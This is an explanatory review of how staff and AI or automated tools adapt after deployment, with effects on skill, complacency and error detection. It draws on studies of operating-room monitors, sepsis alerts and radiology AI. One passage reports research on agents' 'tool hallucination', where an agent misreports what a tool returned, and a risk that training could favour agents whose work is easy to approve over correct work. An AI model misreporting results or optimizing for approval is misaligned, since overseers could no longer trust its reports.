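# Whether people or AI tools adapt after deployment, and what this does to skill and error detection

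## What can change once a tool is in use

When a hospital, an airline or an accounting firm brings an automated tool into skilled work, the people who use it usually change what they check, when they check it and which parts of the job they still do by hand. The tool's makers or owners may also update its model, change its alarm threshold or rewrite its manual. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were documenting such changes in cockpits and operating rooms decades before the current wave of AI. Much of that research is about whether people keep their skills, whether an organisation could still manage without the tool, and whether anybody notices when the tool is wrong.

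Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, followed the introduction of a new computerised patient monitor in cardiac anaesthesia and observed how physicians worked with it during 22 operations, most of which involved a heart-lung machine. The monitor was conventional software that did not learn from data, but this matters less here because the staff reacted mostly to the screen and menus.

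The old equipment was a set of separate devices, each showing one kind of measurement. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen, Cook and colleagues, 1994) describes its replacement in more detail. The new monitor put everything on a single screen with windows and a large tree of menus, so physicians could see only part of the data at a time. They had to call up related readings one after another and clear away old windows before these covered something important. This extra work increased when the patient was in trouble or the operation was moving fast, which is when nobody had attention to spare. Wiener had already named this pattern "clumsy automation", in which automation helps during quiet periods and adds work during busy ones. *User customisation of medical devices* (Randell, 2003), which summarises the study, reports that the default display also made rapid changes in blood pressure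 and heart rate hard to notice and their size hard to judge.

One of the physicians' two responses was to change the monitor's set-up so that they could go on working as before, which Cook and Woods called system tailoring. During the morning start-up they opened a window that plotted the three blood pressures they cared about on a fixed scale. This took 16 to 30 menu selections along three branches of the menu tree, and they also had to reorder the variables so that the window would not cover other traces. They then left the layout alone. Woods and colleagues point out that this gave up much of the flexibility that was supposed to be the monitor's advantage, and that the physicians used only a small part of the menus over the first three months.

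They also changed how they worked to fit the monitor, which is called task tailoring. They shifted their use of the screen to calm periods of the operation and settled on fixed routes through the menus to avoid getting lost.

Users do both kinds of tailoring. Cook and Woods were not comparing users with manufacturers, so their distinction does not quite match the question of whether the people or the tool adapted. That question needs its own terms.

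### Terms

Human adaptation means that users change their tasks, habits or attention to suit the tool. For example, an anaesthetist adapts by finishing any work in the tool's menus before the busy part of the operation.

Tool revision means changing a tool's model, thresholds, interface or instructions after deployment. If a hospital raises the score at which its software warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it has revised the tool, even if the vendor's code stays the same.

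System tailoring falls between tool revision and human adaptation. The anaesthetists altered the interface, but they had to do it themselves at start-up, and no other hospital benefited. A workable rule is to count a change as tool revision if it stays in the tool, and as human adaptation if people have to keep redoing it. By that rule, the nurses Randell watched in three Scottish intensive care units were adapting when they reset the alarm limits at the start of a shift. They set narrower limits if they were anxious about the patient and wider ones if they were experienced and confident. The case is close, though, because the makers had designed the limits to be adjustable.

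Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a radiologist who used to find small tumours alone might no longer be able to after years of reading scans on which software had marked them. To detect deskilling, researchers have to measure unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the tool, as they have done in colonoscopy.

Workflow lock-in occurs when staffing, procedures and skills have come to depend on a tool, making it difficult to remove or replace. For example, a clinic that stopped employing a second reader when it adopted the software would have to find another one before turning the software off. Lock-in can happen without deskilling, since the clinic could have too few readers even if those who remain are as skilled as before.

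Automation bias means following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a pharmacist might approve the software's proposed dose even though the chart on the desk shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. Complacency means checking a tool less because it has usually been right. An analyst who verified every figure in January might verify only one in fifty by December. The two often occur together, but automation bias requires an actual error that the user accepts, while a complacent user may go a year without harm if the tool makes no mistakes.

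Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had, but people also use the word for two other situations. A trainee who has worked with the tool from the first day may never have acquired the skill. An experienced person, or a whole department, may also decide to stop using a skill because the time is better spent elsewhere. A firm that no longer has its staff add up ledgers by hand has made this choice, and can reverse it while some of them still remember how. All three situations can produce the same poor score on a single test with the tool switched off. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs at least an earlier measurement of the same people and some knowledge of what they or their managers intended. The difference matters because refresher practice is a sensible response to a faded skill, but somebody who never learned it needs teaching from the beginning.

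### Who can catch an error

The user can catch a tool's error when it happens, the institution during review, and the developer from data. Each has different information and can fail independently.

The user can see the patient, the aircraft or the accounts, and only the user can act before any harm is done. But the user may notice that something has gone wrong without noticing that the tool is the cause. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, reconstructed such a case from heart surgery, involving a conventional, non-learning computer-controlled drug pump. The patient's blood pressure was above 160, and an anaesthetist started a drug to lower it. The pump sounded an alarm. Someone found a closed valve in the tubing and opened it, and because of the way the staff had assembled the pump, the drug now ran straight through. It ran too fast to form separate drops for the sensor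 to count, so the pump repeated the same alarm message, which seemed to mean that nothing was flowing. The pressure was falling by then, and the anaesthetist switched the pump off, which cut the power but did not stop the flow. The pressure dropped below 60. The team gave the right drugs to raise it and quickly put the patient on the heart-lung machine, and the patient came to no lasting harm. But because the pump was off, it did not seem a possible cause, and nobody traced the fall in pressure to it until the bag of drug was nearly empty.

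An institution sees more cases than any one user and has time to think about them, but whether it finds the tool's part in them depends on what its reviewers look for. Woods and colleagues describe an examination of every incident over six months in one medical service. When an awkward computer system had contributed to an incident, the official review rarely discussed how people and the system had interacted. Reviewers focused on the individuals involved and how they should work around the system next time. An institution can therefore review an error without learning anything about the tool.

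Developers are furthest from the event, but they may hold records from hundreds of sites. Pooling those records can reveal a pattern in a fault that affects one patient in a thousand, which would look like bad luck on a single ward. But developers depend on complaints, incident reports, usage logs and, for a predictive tool, a comparison of its predictions with what happened afterwards. Outcome feedback complicates that comparison, because acting on a tool's output changes the records used to judge or retrain it. If the software warns that a patient is deteriorating, and nurses step in and the patient stays well, the record may show a false alarm.

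### Quiet workarounds

When staff work around a device's fault, they can help with the immediate problem but make the developer's job harder. They do it because they answer for the result whether or not the equipment suits the work. If the patient is fine, there is no incident to report, and the device appears to the manufacturer to be working well. Woods and colleagues call it a paradox that designers see less of a tool's faults when people are better at working around them.

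Randell described an intensive care unit that had bought a blood-filtering machine that was also meant to deliver heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The nurses could not change the heparin rate once delivery had begun, so the group responsible for the machine decided to give the drug through a separate syringe pump. This worked for several months. Then suction in the line emptied a whole syringe into one patient at once, though the patient was unharmed. The nurses told the distributor, who told the manufacturer, who replied that heparin should go through the machine. The nurses kept giving it separately, but switched to a different kind of pump that could withstand the pressure.

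As far as Randell's account shows, the manufacturer learned of the workaround when it failed, months after the nurses had found the problem. Its reply addressed the nurses' departure from the instructions but not their reason for it. The workaround also introduced a hazard that the machine's own delivery might not have had. A workaround can protect patients most of the time and still be dangerous in circumstances its inventors did not foresee.

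Something similar happened at British Airways. Airbus A320 pilots could set a descent as either an angle or a rate, and they could enter a number meant for one while the autopilot, again a system that did not learn from data, was set to the other. After a crash near Strasbourg in which a crew had apparently done this, the airline's head of safety, Captain C. Seaman, learned that its training captains had put together some informal training against this mistake. The airline had also had such an incident itself. Yet the A320 pilots Seaman met were reluctant to admit that the design might be at fault. Woods and colleagues quote Seaman calling the design shortfall "a trap ready to catch a poor unsuspecting soul". The training may well have prevented accidents at British Airways, but it could not help crews at other airlines.

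A workaround can also hide gaps in understanding from the users themselves. Cook and Woods note in their 1994 chapter that people who stick to a few well-practised methods seldom run into what they don't understand about a device. In a study of cockpit automation, a pilot said "I never knew that I did not know this" just after running into such a gap.

Randell objects to treating every workaround as a violation, and the objection seems fair. The heparin decision was collective, and nurses learning the set-up asked about it openly, so it was quiet only from the manufacturer's point of view. Staff in all three units also described reporting problems and waiting a long time for an answer, if one came at all. In those conditions, a workaround may be the only repair available. Randell suggests that hospital risk managers should know about such changes and assess them, and that designers should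 consider leaving room for safe ones.

### Which side carries the burden

Users and tools often change together. Randell cites earlier writers on office software who spoke of "co-adaptation" and "co-evolution". In a real workplace, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the people or the tool did most of the adapting than to ask which of them adapted. In the heparin case, the nurses changed their method twice, and the account reports no change to the machine.

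A rough way to tell whether the tool or its users have adapted is to look at where the fix is kept. An agency nurse who arrives on a Sunday night gets a software fix automatically, but someone has to teach the nurse a fix that depends on staff habits, and it lasts only as long as people remember to teach it. Changing the tool has a drawback too, because users learn where a tool is reliable, and a new version may be wrong where the old one was right. Update compatibility is the degree to which a revised tool is still right in the cases where users learned to trust the old one. It can be low even when the revision improves average accuracy.

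### What different studies can establish

The best way to find out how and why people adapt is to watch them at work, as Randell did, and as Cook and Woods did. But a few dozen operations or a few wards cannot show how common an adaptation is, and observation alone does not measure lost skill. Surveys reach more people, but they record what people believe about their skills, which may be mistaken. Tests of unassisted performance before and after a tool arrives can show that a skill has declined, though something else may have changed in the same months. Simulators let researchers stage rare failures safely, but participants know they are in a simulator. Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence of cause, but they usually last hours or days, while deskilling and lock-in may take years. Monitoring records cover long periods and many sites but contain only what somebody chose to log.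 Accident investigations can establish that a particular sequence of events can lead to harm, but they provide little evidence of how often people recover from that sequence. Investigators also know the outcome. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe an experiment in which anaesthesiologists judged identical care to be substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral.

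## Theory: why skills fade, workflows become fixed and errors go unseen

The best-known explanation of why automation erodes skill comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial process plants, with a few examples from aircraft cockpits. The automatic controllers in those plants followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Writers on AI still rely on Bainbridge's argument because most of its premises are about people, though some fit a clinic or an office better than others.

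### Bainbridge's premises

A designer who regards the operator as unreliable will automate as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails. The operator's share of the job is therefore small but includes the hardest cases.

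Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, they make few adjustments and the process settles quickly. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the process swings around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades especially quickly. An operator who has spent years watching the controls may therefore handle them like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

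Bainbridge expected the knowledge needed to diagnose faults to fade too. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would have no way to acquire. If the same is true of AI, testing experienced specialists soon after a tool is introduced could give reassuring results that would not hold for their successors.

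Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system lacks this detailed picture and may have to act before they have time to build one.

Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Automatic alarms can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

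Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the system. Companies install a computer because it can make some decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot repeat those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

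Bainbridge's argument is strongest where automation takes over all normal operation, as it can in a process plant, and weaker where people still do the task. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the software's marks still gets practice, while one who looks only at what the software has marked gets much less. The loss of skill therefore depends on how a department divides the work. Time pressure also differs, since a radiologist can usually take another look and a pilot may not be able to. Bainbridge gives no figures for how quickly these skills fade.

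### Why workflows settle

Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift and having them practise in a simulator. Somebody has to build both into the working day, and research on organisations suggests that the best opportunity to do so may be brief.

Leonard-Barton (1988), in *Implementation as mutual adaptation of technology and organization*, treated the introduction of a new technology as a process in which an organisation modifies the technology to suit its work and also changes its own procedures and skills to suit the technology. Leonard-Barton (1991), in *The role of process innovation and adaptation in attaining strategic technological capability*, added that the larger the benefits an organisation wants from a new system, the more it should expect to change itself. This suggests that the most useful tools are often the hardest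 to remove, because the organisation has changed more to suit them.

In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied three manufacturing and service organisations and found that users explored and modified new technology during a fairly short period after installation. Use then became routine, and unsolved problems often became part of normal practice. Later changes came in bursts, when something unexpected happened or users made a discovery. This pattern differs from the gradual, continuous adaptation that research on innovation had often described. A companion article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, reports that effort and attention often fell sharply after the first few months of use.

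Orsoni's (1996) master's thesis, *Forces Underlying Patterns of Technological Adaptation in Multiple Service Environments*, which Tyre supervised, collects several explanations for why workflows become fixed. People pay close attention to a new technology because it is unfamiliar, and they stop as using it becomes a habit. Pressure to produce leaves less time for experiments. Users lower their expectations to match what the technology already does, and the people who led its introduction move to more urgent projects. Interrupting work to fix one small problem is inefficient, so it can make sense to wait until there are several to fix together.

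Quiet periods are useful because, as Orsoni points out, if a department changes something every week, nobody can tell a lasting feature of the technology from the temporary disruption that follows any change. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that managers at several leading Japanese organisations deliberately took advantage of the way routine use alternated with bursts of change.

The danger for error detection is a fault that shows up late. A ward that discovers in the second week that its software overlooks a certain kind of patient may well change its procedure, but if the fault becomes apparent only in the tenth month, staff may just live with it. They may reconsider only after an unexpected event like the emptied heparin syringe in Randell's study. In Tyre and Orlikowski's account, such events set off new bursts of change.

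Orlikowski later described a less abrupt process. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, adaptation at the firm was ongoing, and much of what was new in people's work at any given point was unanticipated. The two accounts may be compatible, because users can go on adjusting their habits for years after the last change to the software, staffing or official procedure. If so, people must do more of the adapting as a tool gets older.

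### A model of skill and adoption

Settled routines explain why one organisation might leave a problem alone, but not why a whole profession might lose a skill and fail to get it back. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this, using a mathematical model of a population of workers who can do a task either alone or with generative AI.

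Each worker's unassisted skill ranges from a floor, η, to 1. It rises towards 1 while they work alone and falls towards η while they use AI. The other main variable is x, the share of workers who use AI.

In the main examples η is zero, and the payoff from working alone is the worker's skill. The payoff from using AI is b − cx, where b is the basic benefit of AI and cx is a penalty for crowding. AI-assisted work tends to be similar, so each piece is worth less when many people are producing it. Workers occasionally compare payoffs with a randomly chosen colleague and are more likely to copy one who is doing better. They also occasionally switch at random.

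These rules create a feedback loop. As more people use AI, average skill falls, which makes working alone less rewarding and leads still more people to use AI. Crowding weakens this loop, because each new user makes AI slightly less rewarding. If random switching is negligible, skill loss outweighs crowding whenever 1 − η is greater than c. For some values of b, the population then has two stable states, one with few AI users and high average skill, and another with nearly everyone using AI and low average skill.

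With b = 0.6 and c = 0.25, if everyone works alone at full skill, working alone yields 1 and using AI yields 0.6, so nobody gains by switching. If everyone uses AI and skill has fallen to zero, working alone yields 0 and using AI yields 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, so again nobody gains by switching. The same technology can therefore sustain either outcome, depending on the population's history.

If the benefit of AI, b, rises slowly in the simplest version of the model, with a little random switching, most people keep working alone until b reaches about 0.925, and then the population switches to AI. If b later falls, perhaps because the price has gone up, people stay with AI until b drops to about 0.325. So if b rose from 0.6 to 0.95 and then returned to 0.6, people would still be using AI and would not have regained their old skills. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

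In the model, anyone who works alone for long enough recovers their skills completely. But people who work alone do worse at first, and workers copy those who are doing well now. An employer could in principle get them out of this trap by paying them to practise.

The simplest version of the model assumes that people who work alone have only average skill. They would actually be better than average because they have been practising, and their good results would encourage others to work alone too. When Frigerio and colleagues allowed for this, the range of b with two stable states shrank to between about 0.79 and 0.96 in one of their main cases, and simulations of 4,000 workers gave broadly similar results. In that case, returning b to 0.6 would restore the old skills, but returning it to 0.85 would not.

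How far the range shrinks depends on how long people stick to one way of working relative to how fast their skills change. Frigerio and colleagues cite research implying that unpractised cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months. If people switch every few days, they all end up with similar skill and the trap stays strong. If they keep to one way of working for months, the trap weakens and can disappear, but the population may split into experts and people who depend on AI. A hospital that looked only at its staff's average unassisted performance could miss this split. With 40% of workers using AI, average skill is 0.6 whether most people are close to 0.6 or most are close to either 0 or 1.

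It is uncertain how much of this applies to clinicians or pilots. Frigerio and colleagues present their results as consequences of the mechanisms they included, not as forecasts. In a hospital or an airline, the employer often decides whether people use a tool, so copying successful colleagues may matter less. Crowding makes sense for stories or designs but hardly for scans, since a correct diagnosis is just as valuable when another radiologist's software makes the same one. Weaker crowding makes the trap harder to leave. When Frigerio and colleagues cut c from 0.25 to 0.10, the value of b at which people gave up AI fell from about 0.79 to 0.65. But AI assistance that keeps people practising raises η, and if η is high enough there is no trap.

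The model also leaves out half of Bainbridge's problem, because its workers never have to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Fewer missed lesions, weaker checking

An invented example shows how the tool's errors and the user's checking combine. Suppose a set of scans contains 1,000 lesions and the software misses 100 of them. A reader independently checks some or all of the scans and finds 80% of the lesions the software missed on those scans. The developer later revises the software so that it misses only 50, but the reader now trusts it more and checks fewer scans.

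| Situation | Software misses | Reader catches | Nobody finds | Share of software's misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, reader checks everything | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Original software, reader checks half | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Revised software, reader checks a quarter | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |

In the last row, the reader checks a quarter of the scans, which contain on average 12.5 of the 50 lesions the software missed, and catches 80% of those, or 10. Total misses are 40, down from 60 when the reader checked half the scans, so patients are better off. But the reader now catches 20% of the software's errors instead of 40%. A hospital would see an improvement if it counted only missed lesions, but a decline if it tested only how well its readers caught the software's errors.

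The result also depends on how much the hospital's readers were checking before the change. If they had been checking everything, switching to the revised software and checking less would have doubled total misses, from 20 to 40.

The reader's skill stays the same throughout the table, so the decline comes entirely from checking less. If skill also halved, so that the reader found only 40% of the missed lesions on the scans checked, 45 lesions would go unfound instead of 40. The difference is small because, by this stage, the reader finds few of the missed lesions even with full skill.

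The loss would matter more if the software got worse. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images the software reads less accurately, and it again misses 100 lesions. A reader who still finds 80% of the missed lesions in the scans they check, but now checks only a quarter of the scans, would leave 80 unfound. One who checks half would leave 60, and one who checks everything would leave 20. The developer would also hear about a smaller share of the misses. If readers reported every miss they caught, reports would have dropped from 40 to 10 after the revision, although the software's misses had only halved.

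The fractions here are made up, and it takes laboratory tests of complacency to find out how much people really cut back their checking.

### Whether a lost skill matters

The same example can support the opposite view. Even if the reader stopped checking altogether, the revised software would miss 50 lesions, fewer than the 60 missed by the original software together with a reader who checked half. If a tool is reliable and always present, the time needed to maintain the old skill might be better spent on something else. Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies but in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal.

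People may also learn when to trust the tool, which lets them check less without catching fewer errors. Suppose the reader with the revised software still checks only a quarter of the scans, but chooses ones that contain 40 of the 50 missed lesions. The reader catches 32 of those and leaves 18 unfound, slightly fewer than the reader who checked everything with the original software. The reader has learned a new skill, though someone who looked only at the amount of checking might call it complacency.

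Losing a skill matters unless the tool is available whenever people need it or the work can wait, as when a clinic postpones routine scans. Bainbridge accepts automatic shutdown as the straightforward solution where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft cannot be shut down in flight. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge thinks the response has to be automatic, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

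The tool also has to remain reliable on the cases it is used on, including rare ones, and someone other than the user must be able to tell if it does not. For example, a hospital could have specialists read a random sample of scans without the software. Those specialists would need to keep the skill, so this argument could justify letting most of the staff lose it, but not all.

How much a fading skill harms error detection also depends on whether people need that skill for checking. Someone who has forgotten long division can still notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too big, but a radiologist who can no longer recognise small tumours will not notice that the software has missed one.

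To learn when to trust a tool, users have to find out about its errors, preferably soon, and the errors have to follow a stable pattern that users can recognise. Users may learn of a missed tumour only years later, if at all, and a revision to the tool can suddenly change the pattern of its errors.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) dispute the claim that people will adapt to AI agents. These agents carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or making payments, while a user supervises and approves some of the actions. On the view they dispute, agents have modest effects on people's thinking, and these will shrink as users learn from experience how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Designing around these effects would then address only a temporary problem.

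Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents are a different kind of tool. Search engine users evaluate results, whereas agent users have to authorise actions, often while a plan is already running. Keeping track of that plan takes much more attention than judging a web page. This is their best point, because it also affects whether users can learn. Users who cannot follow what the agent did may never find out which approvals were mistakes.

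Their second answer is that evidence of harm is already appearing. They cite users who report that their abilities are slipping or that they struggle to stay attentive, and an EEG study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is weaker, because people can misjudge their own skills and brain activity during assisted writing doesn't measure what the writers could do later without help. Neither kind of evidence shows that the effects would last as users gained experience, which is the point in dispute.

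They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and that better models can be worse in some respects. They cite research in which improving a model's reasoning increased "tool hallucination", where an agent invents a software tool or misreports what one returned. Rapid change could undermine what users have learned about when to trust an agent. But if newer agents make fewer mistakes overall, fewer errors might get through even if users catch a smaller share of them, as in the lesion example.

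That possibility depends on the agents continuing to improve, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how poor oversight could interfere. Developers often train models on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents whose work is easy to approve over agents whose work is correct. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed the whole process. If it does occur, nobody can assume that the tool will stay reliable after its users have lost the skill to judge it.

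Their remedies include regular practice without AI, which resembles Bainbridge's period of manual control in each shift. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling users in advance that some errors are planted, and revealing each one straight afterwards, might reduce this loss of trust, but that would need testing with real users.

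## Field studies and surveys of clinicians

Researchers have mostly studied how clinicians adapt to AI by watching them work and asking them about it, as Cook and Woods did with a patient monitor in the operating room. That monitor only displayed measurements, but the AI tools in the newer studies make predictions or proposals, so staff have to decide whether to believe the tool as well as how to fit it into their workday.

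Two of these tools warn of sepsis. Sepsis can develop within hours, and no single test confirms it, so clinicians often cannot tell at the time whether a warning is wrong.

### An alert's path at Duke

*The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that nurses at Duke University's health system in North Carolina dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier warning system. When Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system, in its emergency department in November 2018, it therefore sent the alerts to a single nurse rather than to everyone treating the patient.

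*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) describes software that collected data from a hospital's electronic records every five minutes. Once an hour, a model estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and every five minutes a separate program checked whether anyone already met the hospital's criteria for it. A tablet showed each patient as a coloured card, with black for patients who met the criteria and red for those at high risk. On an average day there were about 14 black cards and 7 red ones.

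The tablet belonged to the rapid response team, whose nurses look after patients throughout the hospital. For each black or red card, the nurse on duty read the patient's chart and phoned the attending physician, the senior emergency department doctor in charge of the patient. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment list and followed up on the tests and drugs due within three and six hours. The emergency department's staff still did all the testing and treatment.

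The nurse and the physician could therefore each stop an alert, but the nurse had only the chart, while the physician could examine the patient and so was better able to stop it. One nurse explained that if a physician was not worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them". In practice, mainly the physician checked the model.

Before launch, the team based the alert threshold partly on how much work one nurse could handle, and settled on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour.

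### Repair work

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. The two groups had barely worked together before. Some physicians worried at first that they might be sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. Others found the calls disruptive, especially when they already knew what the nurse was telling them.

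The nurses developed their own ways of making the calls go better. They waited until they could discuss several patients from the same part of the department in one call, and they avoided phoning just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, and others mentioned a detail from the chart to show they had read it.

Data & Society, a research institute, summarises a report by Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins that calls this "repair work". In their account, the new system disrupted relations between the professions, and nurses did most of the repair, which few people noticed or valued. This was also human adaptation, because the software stored none of the nurses' tactics.

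The nurses also felt uncomfortable phoning about a high-risk patient when the chart held little information, so they sometimes waited for more. Sandhu and colleagues point out that the model's predictions were already good within the first hour of a patient's arrival, so waiting lost some of the early warning. But it gave the nurses information to check the prediction against.

The Duke team changed the tool in response to some of what the nurses were doing. Nurses had started filling in a standard paper form alongside the tablet. A new version in January 2019 let them comment on any patient, raised the comment limit from 80 to 200 characters and marked treatments that a physician had ordered but nobody had yet given. The team also redirected follow-up calls about treatment to the bedside nurse. These calls had previously gone to a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on.

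After the interviews, the team made the graphs of each patient's risk over time less prominent. It also stopped requiring nurses to call about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, which removed many of the calls that gave physicians no new information. Nurses had received hands-on training before the launch, while physicians had learned about the system from meetings and emails. Sandhu and colleagues suggest that future versions address the nurses' delays through training or a different workflow, but the changes they report are to the app and the rules for calling.

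Few hospitals are likely to respond to feedback this well. Duke's developers worked in the same organisation as the users, the tablet had a bookmark for a feedback survey, and a committee of nurses, physicians and managers approved the changes. Sendak estimates that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting trainees.

### Who noticed the faults

Nurses at Duke thought the Sepsis Watch model was accurate, and mostly physicians pointed out its mistakes. One physician had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about them, and had received false alarms about patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Another was willing to bet that ordering blood cultures would lead to a Sepsis Watch call an hour later.

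This second physician had probably noticed a real pattern. Sendak confirms that the model used clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, as inputs because this improved its predictions. An alert set off by a physician's own suspicion is therefore not an independent second opinion, and a physician who did not realise this might take the call as confirmation of that suspicion.

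Nurses and physicians may have disagreed because they saw different patients. Nurses spent their time on patients Sepsis Watch had flagged, some of whom later arrived in the nurses' own unit with sepsis. Nurses also received weekly reports on the programme. Physicians saw the patients the tool had missed. Several physicians asked to be told about cases they had missed and the tool had caught, which would have helped them learn when to trust it.

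Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop the programme, and some of the researchers are named as inventors of the model. This could have made the findings too favourable, so the criticisms are probably more reliable than the praise.

Neither study measured skill, but there is little reason to expect much deskilling among the physicians, because they still made every diagnosis. One physician reported being more alert to sepsis at the thought of the nurses watching. The nurses took on a new task, and they thought someone who knew little about sepsis might rely on the model too heavily.

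### Building the wait into the software

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), based mainly at Johns Hopkins University, interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital about another sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Unlike the previous system, TREWS sent alerts directly to the clinicians treating the patient, through the electronic record, without a nurse relaying them. A physician or other prescriber was asked to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information was available.

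The developers' most important revision was to make TREWS wait for a sign that an organ was failing before it sent an alert, because clinicians wanted to be able to check a warning against the patient in front of them. At Duke, nurses had dealt with much the same problem by waiting for more information to appear in the chart.

The software fix worked the same way for everyone and did not depend on a nurse's confidence. But it delayed alerts to clinicians who would have been willing to act sooner, whereas a nurse at Duke could decide case by case. Henry and colleagues think the delay probably helped clinicians trust the system. It should also make false alarms easier to recognise, since clinicians have something to look for at the bedside. Interviews cannot establish whether these benefits were worth the lost warning time.

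Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts from TREWS, a sepsis alert tool, and confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they evaluated. The frequent false alarms gave them practice at disagreeing with the tool and less reason to become complacent. However, TREWS also failed to flag 18% of the patients who had sepsis, so detecting those cases depended on someone suspecting sepsis without an alert.

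Most of the clinicians could not explain how TREWS differed from the simpler rule-based alert it had replaced, and some wrongly thought it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. Henry and colleagues found that this did not discourage them from using TREWS. The misunderstanding could still make errors harder to catch, because someone with the wrong idea of how a tool works may look for the wrong kind of mistake. The clinicians did learn from watching how TREWS behaved with different patients, which may be more useful than understanding its mathematics.

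### Unexplained results and unreadable images

Having time to investigate may matter more than getting an explanation from the tool. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and assess children's bone age. In all three departments, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first impression and gave no reasons, which left the radiologist less certain.

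Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly used the AI's results to reconsider their own judgement. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the AI's findings to their own knowledge. This took a lot of effort, and they were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists regularly ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection.

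Radiologists who ignore the AI keep practicing their own skills and stop its errors from reaching patients. But if they never follow up on disagreements, they do not learn when the AI is right. Radiologists who accept its results without reflection do not learn this either, and they also let its errors through.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying out a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Nurses photographed patients' retinas for the system to assess. With limited resources, the clinics could not always meet the system's strict standards for image quality. Lighting varied from clinic to clinic, and the system rejected some blurred or partly dark photographs as "ungradable", sometimes when the nurse thought they were good enough.

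The original study protocol sent every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the researchers changed the protocol after seeing this, so that eye specialists first reviewed the image alongside the patient's records. The account describes no change to the system's quality threshold, so people compensated for its strictness.

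This fault was easy to notice because the system flagged the image as unreadable and the nurse could look at the same photograph. If the system had classified a poor image as healthy, the nurse might have had no reason to check it. A strict image-quality threshold creates extra work, but it makes the tool's limits visible.

### A year with a radiotherapy planner

None of these studies followed individual clinicians' skills over time. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It covers the first 12 months of an AI planning tool, given the pseudonym RadPlan, at a North American hospital system with five sites.

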